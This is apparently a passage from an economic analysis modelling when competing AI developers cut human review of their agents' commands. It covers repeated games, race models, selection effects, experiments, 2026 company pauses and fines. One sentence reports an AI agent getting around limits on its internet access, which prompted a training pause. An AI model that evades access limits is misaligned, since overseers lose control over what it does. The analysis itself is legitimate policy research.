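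With w = 0.5, A's utility is 5 a year if both keep oversight, 6 if A alone cuts it and 2.5 if both cut it. A gains 1 this year by cutting oversight, but loses 2.5 in every later year, when both have cut it. Those later losses are worth 2.5·δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 1 if δ is 0.29 or more.

For any weight, two effects matter:

- A's own cut raises its utility by (t + h)·(w − w*) a year.
- B's cut lowers A's utility by (t + h)·(1 − w·w*) a year.

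If A cuts oversight, it gets the first effect from this year on and suffers the second from next year on. The delay makes the second worth δ times as much, so A keeps its reviewers if

δ ≥ (w − w*)/(1 − w·w*)

The method comes from the economics of cartels, but the formula is newly derived from the base game. With w* = 0.25, the minimum δ is 0 at w = 0.25, about 0.29 at w = 0.5, about 0.62 at w = 0.75 and 1 at w = 1. Crossing the tipping point therefore doesn't end oversight by itself.

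Mutual restraint does end when firms care only about relative standing (w = 1), because retaliation no longer deters them. If B responds to A's cut in oversight by cutting too, the two firms are only level again, as they were before A cut, and A has had a year in the lead.

The formula also covers firms that would race for profit alone. At a real gain of 3, where w* is −0.25, two firms with no interest in standing keep oversight if δ is at least 0.25. At a real gain of 7, δ would have to be at least 1.25, which no firm can have. Both firms earn more without reviewers at that gain, so the threat of retaliation deters neither.

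Above the tipping point, the threat is credible because cutting is the dominant choice in any single year, so neither firm would want to restore its reviewers alone. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to cut from the first year onwards. Repetition makes it possible for both firms to keep their reviewers, but only if each expects the other to do so.

Permanent retaliation is also dangerous because one false alarm ends oversight forever. Under a milder rule, both firms cut oversight for a fixed number of years and then restore it. Firms that care more about standing need a longer punishment. At w = 0.5, one year is enough if δ is at least 0.4. At w = 0.75, one year is never enough, and two years are enough only if δ is at least 0.86.

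If only one firm cares much about standing, the other's threat to cut oversight for good may not be credible. Suppose A has w = 0.5 and B has w = 0.1. Once A has cut, B's utility is 5.1 a year if it keeps its reviewers and 4.5 if it dismisses them, so B would not carry out the threat. B could instead punish A by cutting for one year while A keeps its reviewers, after which both keep their reviewers. This works if δ is at least 0.29, provided both firms expect A to cut for good if B lets the first offense pass. But A must accept the punishment without retaliating, which is a lot to expect of a firm that wants to be ahead.

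### Relative profit and collusion

Two firms that both hold back so that neither loses out are in the same position as a cartel, and economists have studied how a concern for standing affects cartels. *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior* (Matsumura and Matsushima, 2012) adds relative performance to firms' objectives and treats a greater emphasis on it as more intense competition. According to the abstract that Sokol posted, more competition in this sense makes collusion less stable. The formula above implies the same, since the least δ rises with w.

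They contrast their finding with the two textbook models of competition between two firms. In the Cournot model, firms choose how much to produce. In the Bertrand model, they choose prices, and the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Bertrand competition is usually considered fiercer, but collusion is less stable in the Cournot model.

With the utility used here, and assuming identical firms, constant costs and linear demand, the lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price is (3 − w)²/((3 − w)² + 8(1 − w)) under Cournot competition and (1 + w)/2 under Bertrand competition. These formulas are new calculations and may differ in detail from Matsumura and Matsushima's.

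| w | Mutual oversight (w* = 0.25) | Cournot cartel | Bertrand cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In all three cases, no firm with w = 1 can be held to an agreement, however patient it is. The cases differ when w is low, because a cartel member is always tempted to cheat, even if it cares only about profit, whereas a firm below the tipping point keeps its reviewers without any threat.

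### Cuts that rivals see too late

A firm can retaliate only against a cut that it knows about. Suppose B learns of A's cut after k years instead of one. The penalty then starts k years later, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (w − w*)/(1 − w·w*)

| w | Least δ if B learns after 1 year | Least δ if B learns after 4 years | Longest delay that works at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 11 years |
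| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1 year |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The table assumes that B learns nothing from losing customers to A in the meantime. In practice, B might guess that A has cut oversight, but it could be wrong, since A may have become cheaper for other reasons. A rival can see that a product has changed, but not whether anyone read the agent's commands before it ran them.

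Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a similar problem for two AI firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. A safety threshold advances at a fixed rate, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They focus on equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and safety. Racing is the only such equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also favor pacing.

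In the model, both firms do better by pacing at the safety threshold than by racing if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β). The effective hazard is a constant yearly risk that stands in for the whole path of risk, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race with neither ahead. If such racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, pacing is better once the hazard exceeds 5% a year.

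Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its new capabilities until it deploys them. A longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms in their model care only about profit. If they also cared about relative standing, a hidden lead would presumably tempt them more.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds uncertainty about whether the other firm is rational. Two firms can each stop racing, but each takes time to detect that the other has stopped. If trust is low, neither ever stops. If it is intermediate, rational firms may stop at once or never. If it is high, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and the probability that two rational firms never stop has an upper limit. That limit is 25% when trust is twice the level at which the high range begins. The most tempting way to cheat is to stop slightly later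 than the other firm, and this is also the hardest to distinguish from an honest delay.

Inspections can substitute for repeated meetings when the parties make a single agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to pause and pay for monitoring. If one breaks the agreement and the other finds out in time, both go back to racing. Let T be a country's payoff from an undetected breach, C its payoff if both comply and R its payoff if both race. A country does at least as well by complying if the chance that a breach goes undetected is at most (C − R)/(T − R).

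With the base game's utilities at w = 0.5, that fraction is 2.5/3.5, so monitoring must catch at least 29% of breaches. This equals the least δ, as it always does in the base game, because detection and patience both scale the same penalty. At w = 0.75 monitoring must catch 62% of breaches, and at w = 1 it must catch all of them. Monitoring also costs money, so an agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed costs less than the most that both countries would pay to avoid a race. Even then, the countries may expect each other to race and fail to agree.

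### Wins and accidents that end the game

If both firms know which year will be the last, the threat of retaliation fails. Nobody can retaliate after the last year, so above the tipping point both cut oversight in that year. Cutting the year before then brings no further retaliation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end avoids this, provided it is unlikely to come soon. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), strategies that return cooperation for cooperation can thrive when each round has a 10% chance of being the last. When the chance is 75%, cooperation collapses and exploitative strategies spread. For players who don't otherwise discount the future, these chances correspond to a δ of 0.9 and 0.25.

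A decisive win has the same effect as a last round, and a firm can bring it about by cutting. Suppose that a firm that cuts alone has a probability q of gaining a lead so large that its rival's retaliation no longer affects it. It then stays ahead, with the payoff of a lone cutter in every later year. Only the remaining probability, 1 − q, leads to retaliation, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ (w − w*)/((1 − q)·(1 − w·w*))

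At w = 0.5, no amount of patience is enough once q exceeds 71%. The limit is 38% at w = 0.75 and 16% at w = 0.9. A win worth more than a lone cutter's usual advantage would lower these limits further. A hidden cut is more likely to produce such a lead, since the lead has longer to grow. In Gan's calibration, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

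Firms also cannot retaliate after an accident that none of them survives, so fear of the accident must restrain them directly, through the shared harm. Suppose each firm expects to earn 10 a year and δ is 0.9, so its future earnings are worth 90 today. If a lone cut has a 1% chance of putting both firms out of business, that adds 0.9 to the shared harm, which raises the tipping point from 0.25 to 0.39. The prospect of retaliation might still deter a firm above that point, but if it cuts anyway and the accident happens, its rival cannot retaliate.

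### Reciprocity in a population of developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask whether reciprocity protects safety when developers don't calculate but copy whoever does better. Pairs of developers race over W rounds to reach supremacy in some field of AI. Each follows one of three strategies:

- Always Safe pays the cost of precautions in every round.
- Always Unsafe skips them and moves s times as fast.
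- Conditionally Safe takes precautions in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

The two developers share a benefit b in each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize B. An unsafe developer may lose everything in a disaster, which becomes more likely as the share of rounds in which it was unsafe rises. Its unsafe conduct may also come to light in any round, and it then loses that round's benefit.

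Han and colleagues distinguish short races, where the prize outweighs everything earned along the way, from long races, where the yearly benefits matter more. The table applies their formulas to a cost of 1, a benefit of 4 and an unsafe speed of 1.5. Each entry is the disaster risk above which the statement is true. As before, a strategy "spreads" if it earns more than Always Unsafe in an evenly split population.

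| | All do better if all are safe | Always Safe spreads | Conditionally Safe spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short race | 33% | 78% | 78% |
| Long race, unsafe conduct never exposed | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| Long race, exposed half the time | 33% | any risk | 17% |

In a short race, reciprocity doesn't change the familiar range, from 33% to 78%, in which unsafe development spreads at everyone's expense. The unsafe developer gains half a step in the first round. A rival that copies it from then on moves at the same speed and never catches up, so, as with any decisive win, matching the winner's conduct can't take the prize away.

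In a long race, reciprocity protects safety because an unsafe developer hopes to make most of its gains in later rounds, when its rival will be unsafe too. If the risk is between 50% and 64% and nobody exposes unsafe conduct, the Conditionally Safe strategy spreads, while Always Safe would lose out. But Conditionally Safe also spreads when the risk is between 25% and 50%, where developers would earn more if they all took the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, but that follows only if the developers' earnings are all that matters.

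When exposure is likely, Always Safe does better than Conditionally Safe. A safe developer gets the whole benefit of a round in which its rival is exposed, while one that has copied its rival risks exposure too.

More competitors weaken reciprocity in short races. With five teams instead of two, the risk above which safety spreads rises from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe team is enough to win the prize. Harm that also falls on safe rivals has little effect in short races, but in long races without exposure it raises the threshold for Conditionally Safe from 25% to 50% if it hurts the rival as much as the developer that caused it. A reciprocator then suffers from its rival's disasters as well as losing the benefit of restraint.

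The model gives Conditionally Safe perfect information about its rival's last move, which is generous for something as hard to observe as human review.

The 2026 race experiment came with a newer version of the model. Fernández Domingos and Han set a prize of 100 for winning and add a fourth strategy, which is unsafe in the first round and then copies its rival. Against Always Safe, this strategy takes one unsafe step and wins by half a step at almost no risk, so Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any risk level they consider.

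At a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, the only symmetric equilibria are Always Unsafe and the new strategy, which lead to the same unsafe play. At 60%, two developers who are always unsafe expect to earn about 27 each, while two safe ones would earn 59 each. At 90%, Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium, but this depends on the game's rule that only a winner can lose its earnings. Against an unsafe rival, a reciprocator stays half a step behind and keeps what it has earned, while the rival wins the prize and will probably lose everything. Accidents with AI agents can also hurt whoever is in second place, so this result only weakly supports the idea that reciprocity would protect human oversight at high risk.

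## How large the weight is and how precisely the threshold can be located

No published study appears to estimate w for an AI developer or a government. The tipping point in the running example is 0.25, but whether real competitors are above or below such a point depends on how much they care about standing and why. They could care because they want status, fear for their security, or are paid according to relative performance. The weight could also come from selection, which removes competitors that fall behind.

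### Tastes, threats and contracts

Some people enjoy beating a rival, and the spite experiments come closest to measuring how much weight they put on it. The tipping point in these experiments is 0.3, so a player who deliberately withholds money has a weight above 0.3, and one who notices the chance to get ahead but still invests has a weight below it. Both kinds of player seem to have taken part in Shanghai, which suggests that the weight varies even within one group of students.

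Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, cite experiments from the 1970s as evidence that players consider relative as well as absolute payoffs. They add that economists have since studied such concerns as inequity aversion. But a dislike of inequality is not evidence that w is positive.

A government can act on the gap without caring about it for its own sake. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* derives the concern for relative gains from the constraints that states face. The following example is not his model, but it shows how a constraint can act like a preference. Two states each want only to end up as rich as possible. Once both have their payoffs, the richer one uses its advantage to take κ dollars from the poorer for every dollar of the gap. State i ends up with

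πᵢ + κ·(πᵢ − πⱼ)

This is Grieco's formula with κ in place of k, so the state acts as if its weight w were κ/(1 + κ). In the running example, the state keeps oversight at κ = 0.25, where w is 0.2, and cuts it when κ exceeds 1/3. If the losses from using force become too great, κ falls to zero and so does w, although neither government's tastes have changed. A lead in AI that let one state dictate terms to another would raise both κ and w. At κ = 9, for example, w is 0.9.

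Pay is the only source of w that an outsider could find in a document. Suppose a chief executive's shares earn her s cents for each dollar of her firm's profit, and her bonus pays b cents for each dollar by which that profit exceeds the rival's. Her weight w is b/(s + b). If she gets 0.9 cents from the shares and 0.1 from the bonus, w is 0.1. The bonus would have to pay 0.3 cents for w to reach the tipping point of 0.25.

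Fear of future losses should enter the calculation only once. When A alone cuts oversight, it loses 1 and opens a gap of 3 over B. If each dollar of lead later brings in 20 cents of profit, the gap is worth 0.6 to A, less than the 1 it loses. An analyst who adds the 0.6 to A's payoff and also gives A a weight of 0.2 on standing because A fears falling behind counts the same fear twice. The gap then seems to be worth 1.2, and A wrongly appears ready to cut oversight.

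### Selection among a few competitors

A weight on standing can also arise without anyone wanting to be ahead, if those who fall behind drop out or copy the leaders. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it resists newcomers who use a different one. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, shows that in a finite population a player with such a strategy is "spiteful", meaning that it acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as raise its own, and does so more strongly the smaller the population is.

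In the base game, N firms meet in random pairs. Suppose all of them keep oversight except one. The firm that cuts oversight earns 9, its partner earns 6 and everyone else earns 10. The other N − 1 firms, including the partner, earn 10 − 4/(N − 1) on average.

| Firms (N) | The firm that cuts earns | The others earn on average | Weight that selection imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.67 | 0.33 |
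| 5 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 9 | 9.6 | 0.10 |

If firms copy whoever earns more, cutting oversight spreads when there are fewer than five firms and dies out when there are more. In pairwise contests, this copying acts like a weight of 1/(N − 1) on relative standing, where N is the number of firms. The leading AI developers are few enough that copying can favor a firm that accepts a loss to impose a larger one on its rivals.

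A larger population does not help if all the firms share one market, because the shared harm falls on all of them. Each of the others loses 2/(N − 1) + 2, which is more than the 1 that the cutting firm loses, however many firms there are. Selection then works like a weight of 1 on the gap to the average rival.

With two firms and two choices, selection also favors the same choice in all the games of the first section. Duersch and colleagues show that strategies stable in Schaffer's sense correspond to solutions of the game in which players care only about relative payoffs. They also prove that, with two choices, such a game always has one that is at least as good as the other whatever the rival does. In both the hotel firms' coordination game and their game of chicken, that choice is to cut, because a firm that cuts alone ends up ahead. Neill (2004) recounts a similar result from Schaffer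 for the hawk–dove game, which resembles chicken. Stable players choose the aggressive option more often in finite populations than in infinite ones, and most often in the smallest.

Economists disagree about whether markets select in this way. Many have assumed that firms which do not maximize profit eventually disappear. Schaffer argues in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that this fails when firms have market power, because a firm can give up some profit and harm its rivals more than itself. Blume and Easley (2002) find in *Optimality and natural selection in markets* that selection does favor profit-maximizing firms. The two results may be compatible, since this kind of spite helps a firm only if it is large enough to hurt its rivals. The outcome also depends heavily on which competitors selection compares. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) say in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator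 Equation* that the standard model of evolution rules out spite, and they propose a version in which local outcomes decide who spreads.

In a more extreme version of the argument, from the debate about gradual disempowerment, two groups of people, each with its own AI, compete for a week. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other does the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it is probably the one that gave up control. This conclusion depends on the survival rule, which acts like a weight of 1.

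Skeptics reply that both groups might survive, and that what matters is how much power the careful one loses. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the careful group loses almost none, because its AI can pursue power in the same way and leave its people the final say over how to use it. If making AI reliable takes extra work, the group loses more. Suppose the winner takes everything, either group may have a random head start of up to three months, and the careful group spends an extra month on safety. Its chance of winning falls from a half to a third. If the safety work succeeds half the time, the group has a one in six chance of winning with its AI under control.

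The two sides disagree mainly about whether taking care reduces a group's relative power once or continually. A group that loses 1% of its relative power every week has 59% of its rival's power after a year and 35% after two. A group that loses 10% once still has 90%. Paying reviewers is a recurring cost, which supports the pessimists' view. But a firm can lag for years without going out of business. In the running example, B still earns $600,000 per year after A dismisses its reviewers.

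### What experiments have measured

Experiments suggest that the weight a person puts on relative gains changes with the situation. *Motivations for Choice* (Rousseau, 2002) used a survey and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying the opponent and the context. The weight depended on the person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Some people pursued equal outcomes, and others looked at relative gains when they could win something and at absolute gains when they could lose something.

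A person of the last kind has no fixed w, because her choice depends on how the same payoffs are described. Suppose she runs firm A and can cut oversight alone. If she thinks of the result as A earning 9 and B earning 6, she compares the two firms and cuts. If she thinks of it as a loss of 1 for A and 4 for B, she looks only at her own loss and keeps oversight.

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is closer to AI development, but it doesn't measure w either. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their two main preregistered predictions were that participants would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would make them choose it more often. Neither held. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

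They then added a third group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This differs significantly from the other two groups in a simple comparison. However, 69% of the new group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk, and the new group took part months later. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for nationality, age and sex.

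In the exploratory analysis, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. The effect is smaller and just misses significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe than others. Part of the apparent response to the rival may therefore be a tendency that both members of a pair shared.

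The effect of falling behind depends on the participant's own last move. After two Safe choices, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. But after a participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. When the regression doesn't account for how the last moves affect position, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play overall, although this estimate is only marginally significant. The data support the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development only in some situations.

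Even a strong response to the rival would not show that participants cared about standing, because the prize of 100 units can explain it. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival always plays Safe. A participant who also plays Safe ties and earns 59. If she plays Unsafe once, she wins the race and earns 110.4, but with a 10% chance of losing it all, so she expects about 99. If the rival instead plays Unsafe once, a participant who stays Safe earns 8.6, while one who catches up by playing Unsafe once expects about 54. In both cases, someone who wants only money (w = 0) plays Unsafe.

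To measure w, an experiment has to vary a choice's effect on the rival separately from its effect on the person choosing. A statistical model could then estimate how strongly people respond to each. If the response to a dollar lost by the rival is a quarter of the response to a dollar gained oneself, w is 0.25. In the race experiment, raising the maximum risk makes Unsafe less valuable to whoever chooses it, but participants did not respond to the step from 60% to 90%. The experiment therefore gives no reliable estimate of how people respond to their own money, which is needed for comparison with their response to the rival's. Fernández Domingos and Han list the constant competitive structure as a limitation. A simple extension would be to run the same race against a computer program whose winnings go to nobody. If people chose Unsafe less often, that would suggest some had wanted to beat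 another person.

### What AI developers did in 2026

Developers' conduct is the most direct evidence of how much weight they give to relative standing, but several motives can explain it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic once committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

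The transfer alone can explain why a firm pauses only when it has a lead, so such a pause need not be a sign of concern for standing. If a firm with a large lead loses no customers by holding back, t is 0 in the running example and the tipping point is 1.5, so the firm keeps oversight at any weight up to 1. If its rivals are close, t is 2 and the tipping point is 0.25. A firm with a constant weight of 0.5 would therefore hold back when it has a large lead and race when its rivals are close.

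Anthropic gave a different reason, based on the shared harm. It argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on all leading developers, and that if it slowed down alone, less responsible ones could take the lead. A firm that believes this expects its own restraint to prevent less harm. If h falls from 2 to 1, the tipping point falls from 0.25 to zero, and at any lower h the firm cuts oversight even if it gives relative standing no weight. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a firm that wants to win from one that fears what others would do if they won, especially when the former has a reason to claim that fear.

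Anthropic's reasoning suggests a different game from the base game, in which a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change inside the company, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A firm that would hold back if others did is playing a coordination game or a repeated game, or wants to seem to be. Both kinds of game are possible at w = 0.

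One version of a policy is also a weak guide to behavior. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the document four more times, according to its changelog. The policy covers the risks of powerful models, and it cannot show how often an engineer reads an agent's command before it runs.

Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some training while others could continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, announced on 18 August, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

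If its behavior is taken at face value, a firm that holds back alone has a weight below its tipping point at that moment. An incident can raise the tipping point without changing the weight, because the private loss from another accident is larger when regulators and customers are watching. Raising p from 2 to 3 in the running example moves the tipping point from 0.25 to 0.5, so a firm with w = 0.4 would cut before the incident and hold back after it. A short pause also gives up little. Scaling all four quantities down by the same factor leaves w* unchanged, but customers are unlikely to change supplier within two weeks, so t shrinks more than the rest and w* rises. A company that pauses for two weeks may therefore be as keen to win as one that doesn't pause at all.

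A pause that lasted longer or caused the company greater losses would be more informative, provided an outsider could estimate those losses and the accidents the company expected to prevent. The pauses also concern training, so a company could stop a training run while letting its agents work with less review elsewhere.

### How far small errors move the tipping point

Even if we knew w exactly, we could not be sure whether a firm would cut oversight, because the threshold w* depends on four quantities that are hard to measure. The table shows how w* changes when one of them changes by half a unit, or $50,000 a year, and the others stay fixed.

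| Quantity changed | w* if it is half a unit lower | w* if it is half a unit higher |
|---|---|---|
| Real gain (a = 1) | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Transfer (t = 2) | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Private loss (p = 2) | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Shared harm (h = 2) | 0.14 | 0.33 |

A single small error in one of the four values can put the tipping point anywhere from 0.11 to 0.43. If all four values are off by half a unit in the direction that favors cutting, the tipping point is −0.25, and the firm would cut oversight for profit alone. If all four are off by half a unit in the other direction, it is 0.75.

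The threshold w* is hard to locate precisely because it comes from a small difference between larger numbers. If A cuts oversight, it loses 4 through accidents and gains 3 in savings and customers, for a net loss of 1. An error of half a unit in any of these estimates changes the net loss by half. The transfer of customers from B to A matters most because it affects both A's gain and B's loss.

Firms can look up what they pay reviewers, but accidents are rare, so their probability is hard to estimate. Suppose an accident would cost A $2 million, so that p = 2 means a 10% chance of one per year. If A has had no accidents in ten years, the yearly chance could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. That puts p anywhere between 0 and 5.2 and w* anywhere between −0.25 and 1.05, so A could not rule out that it should cut at any weight, or that it should never cut.

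Errors about shared harm can be even larger, because nobody has a record of catastrophes to consult. If h is 20, the tipping point is 0.86. A firm that thinks h is 2, a tenth of its true value, puts the tipping point at 0.25. If its weight is 0.5, it dismisses its reviewers, although by its own standards it should keep them. If its rival makes the same mistake, each loses $4.1 million a year.

Overestimating the danger makes firms too careful by their own standards, and competition may eliminate that error. Among many firms estimating the same danger, the most optimistic are the most likely to cut human oversight. The firms that end up without reviewers may therefore be those with the lowest estimates of the danger rather than those that care most about winning.

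### Weights that differ or stay hidden

In the base game, a firm needs to know only its own weight to decide whether to cut oversight, but an outsider needs to know both firms' weights to predict a race. If each firm's weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both cut 56% of the time and exactly one cuts 38% of the time.

In a coordination game, a hidden weight can start a race between firms that would both rather avoid one. Take the hotel firms' coordination game, where cutting costs a firm 1 if its rival keeps oversight but saves it 1 if the rival has already cut. A firm with no interest in standing keeps its reviewers if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. A firm with weight w needs a probability of at least

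(1 + 2w)/(2 − 2w)

This is 67% at w = 0.1, 88% at w = 0.2 and 100% at w = 0.25. Above w = 0.25, the firm cuts oversight no matter what it expects.

Now let each firm's weight be equally likely to be any number from 0 to 0.3, and let each firm know only its own.

- One firm in six has a weight above 0.25 and cuts, so nobody can be more than 83% sure that the rival will keep its reviewers.
- That isn't enough for firms with weights above 0.18, so they cut too, and the chance that a rival keeps its reviewers falls to 61%.
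- At 61%, only firms with weights below 0.07 still keep theirs, and the chance falls to 22%.
- Since even a firm with no interest in standing needs 50%, every firm cuts.

Five firms in six would have kept their reviewers if they had been sure the rival would keep its own. If the weights ran only from 0 to 0.2, all of them could keep oversight, because no firm would need to be more than 88% sure that its rival would do the same, and each could be certain of it. In this example, a slight chance of meeting a highly competitive rival does as much damage as if every rival were highly competitive. Knowing more about the rival would help here, whereas in some of the race models it adds to the danger.

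Hidden weights do less harm when competitors interact repeatedly. Suppose A has w = 0.5 and does not know whether B will reciprocate or cut in any case. A can keep its reviewers for a year to find out. If B cuts, A has lost 1 unit of utility compared with cutting at once. If B reciprocates, A still gives up that unit in the first year, but both keep oversight and A gains 2.5 a year from the second year on. Waiting is worthwhile if B is at least 40% likely to reciprocate at δ = 0.5, or about 4% likely at δ = 0.9. This assumes that A sees B's cut within a year.

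### Choices that include mistakes

Firms do not always choose what serves them best. Managers miscalculate, or one department drops a review step without telling another. A common way to model this makes the chance of each choice depend on how much is at stake. The probability that a firm cuts oversight is then

1 / (1 + exp(−λ·ΔU))

where ΔU is what the firm gains in utility by cutting and λ measures how reliably it picks the better option. At λ = 0 it tosses a coin, and as λ grows it approaches the exact threshold. In the running example ΔU is 4·(w − 0.25).

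| w | Cuts at λ = 0.3 | Cuts at λ = 1 | Cuts at λ = 3 | Cuts without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 27% | 5% | never |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 50% | indifferent |
| 0.5 | 57% | 73% | 95% | always |
| 0.75 | 65% | 88% | nearly always | always |
| 1 | 71% | 95% | nearly always | always |

At λ = 3, the chance that a firm cuts oversight rises from 10% to 90% between weights on standing of about 0.07 and 0.43. At λ = 1, the same rise would take a range wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. Even a firm with no interest in standing would then cut oversight more than a quarter of the time, so an observer could not conclude from a cut that the firm cared about beating anyone.

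The race experiment gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a model to it in which the same kind of formula gives the chance that a player copies a higher-earning strategy. The best fit had players responding very weakly to earnings. At that setting, a player who compares her strategy with one that earns 32 units more adopts the better one only about 58% of the time. Those 32 units are the difference in earnings between two safe and two unsafe developers at a maximum risk of 60%. Firms with accountants and more money at stake would presumably choose the better strategy more often than people playing for a prize of £2.

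If firms sometimes make mistakes, a modest reduction in rivalry can make them less likely to cut oversight even if it does not cross the tipping point. If λ is 1 and a firm's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4, its chance of cutting oversight falls from 73% to 65%. The same change would make no difference to a firm that made no mistakes, because both weights are above the tipping point of 0.25. A fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would stop such a firm from cutting oversight, but when firms make mistakes it only lowers the chance from 55% to 45%.

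## Fines, compensation and shared gains

Governments and contracts can seldom change how much a firm cares about beating its rival, but they can change what a cut in oversight costs it. In the running example, a firm with w = 0.5 gains 1 unit of utility ($100,000 a year) by cutting oversight, whatever its rival does. A remedy has to remove that gain, and how much that takes depends on who receives the money. The calculations below for fines, compensation and profit sharing are new and use the base game.

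### Who receives the money

A fine F paid to the state lowers the firm's own payoff and leaves the rival's unchanged. Cutting then changes the firm's utility by

(t + h)·(w − w*) − F

so at w = 0.5 the fine must be at least 1. If the firm pays a sum f to its rival instead, it loses f and also sees the rival get f richer, which costs it another w·f. The payment lowers its utility by f·(1 + w), so at w = 0.5 a payment of 2/3 does the work of a fine of 1.

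| w | Least fine paid to the state | Least compensation paid to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

A regulator that knows the firms' payoffs but not their weights can use the bottom row, since a fine of 3 or compensation of 1.5 deters every firm with a weight up to 1. If the charge is too low, both firms cut oversight and pay it. A fine of 0.5 then reduces each firm's payoff from 5 to 4.5, whereas compensation of 0.5 leaves it at 5 because each firm pays the other the same amount.

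If a firm must pay its rival everything the rival loses from the cut (t + h, here 4), the rival's payoff doesn't change, so by the lemma about rivals' payoffs the firm's weight on standing, w, doesn't affect its decision. The firm cuts only if the real gain covers the private loss and both firms' shared harm, which is when cutting leaves the two better off together. Courts rarely award that much, because they don't usually make a firm compensate a rival for customers it won fairly.

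Courts are more likely to make whoever causes an accident pay for the damage. In the running example, the expected damage to the rival is 2. Full liability would therefore exceed the 1.5 needed to cover every weight, and liability for just a third of the damage would be enough at w = 0.5. But a firm can pay only what it has. Suppose the 2 units stand for a 10% chance of an accident that costs the rival $2 million, and A could pay no more than $500,000. A's expected payment is then 0.5, which is below the 0.67 needed at w = 0.5, so A cuts oversight anyway. Liability is least effective against the largest disasters, which may leave nobody able to pay.

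Both charges also depend on catching the firm. If the state discovers one in four cuts, the fine at w = 0.5 must be 4, or $400,000. If it discovers one in ten, the fine must be 10, which is more than the 9 that A earns in a year as the only firm without reviewers. Compensation gives the rival a reason to look for violations, since it collects the money, but also a reason to invent them. A payment of 2/3 from A raises B's utility by 1 if B also has w = 0.5.

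### Passing on part of the profit

Two firms could instead agree that each passes a fraction θ of its payoff to the other. A then keeps (1 − θ)·π_A and receives θ·π_B, and B's payoff changes in the same way. Putting these into A's utility and collecting terms shows that A behaves as if its weight on standing were

(w·(1 − θ) − θ) / (1 − θ − w·θ)

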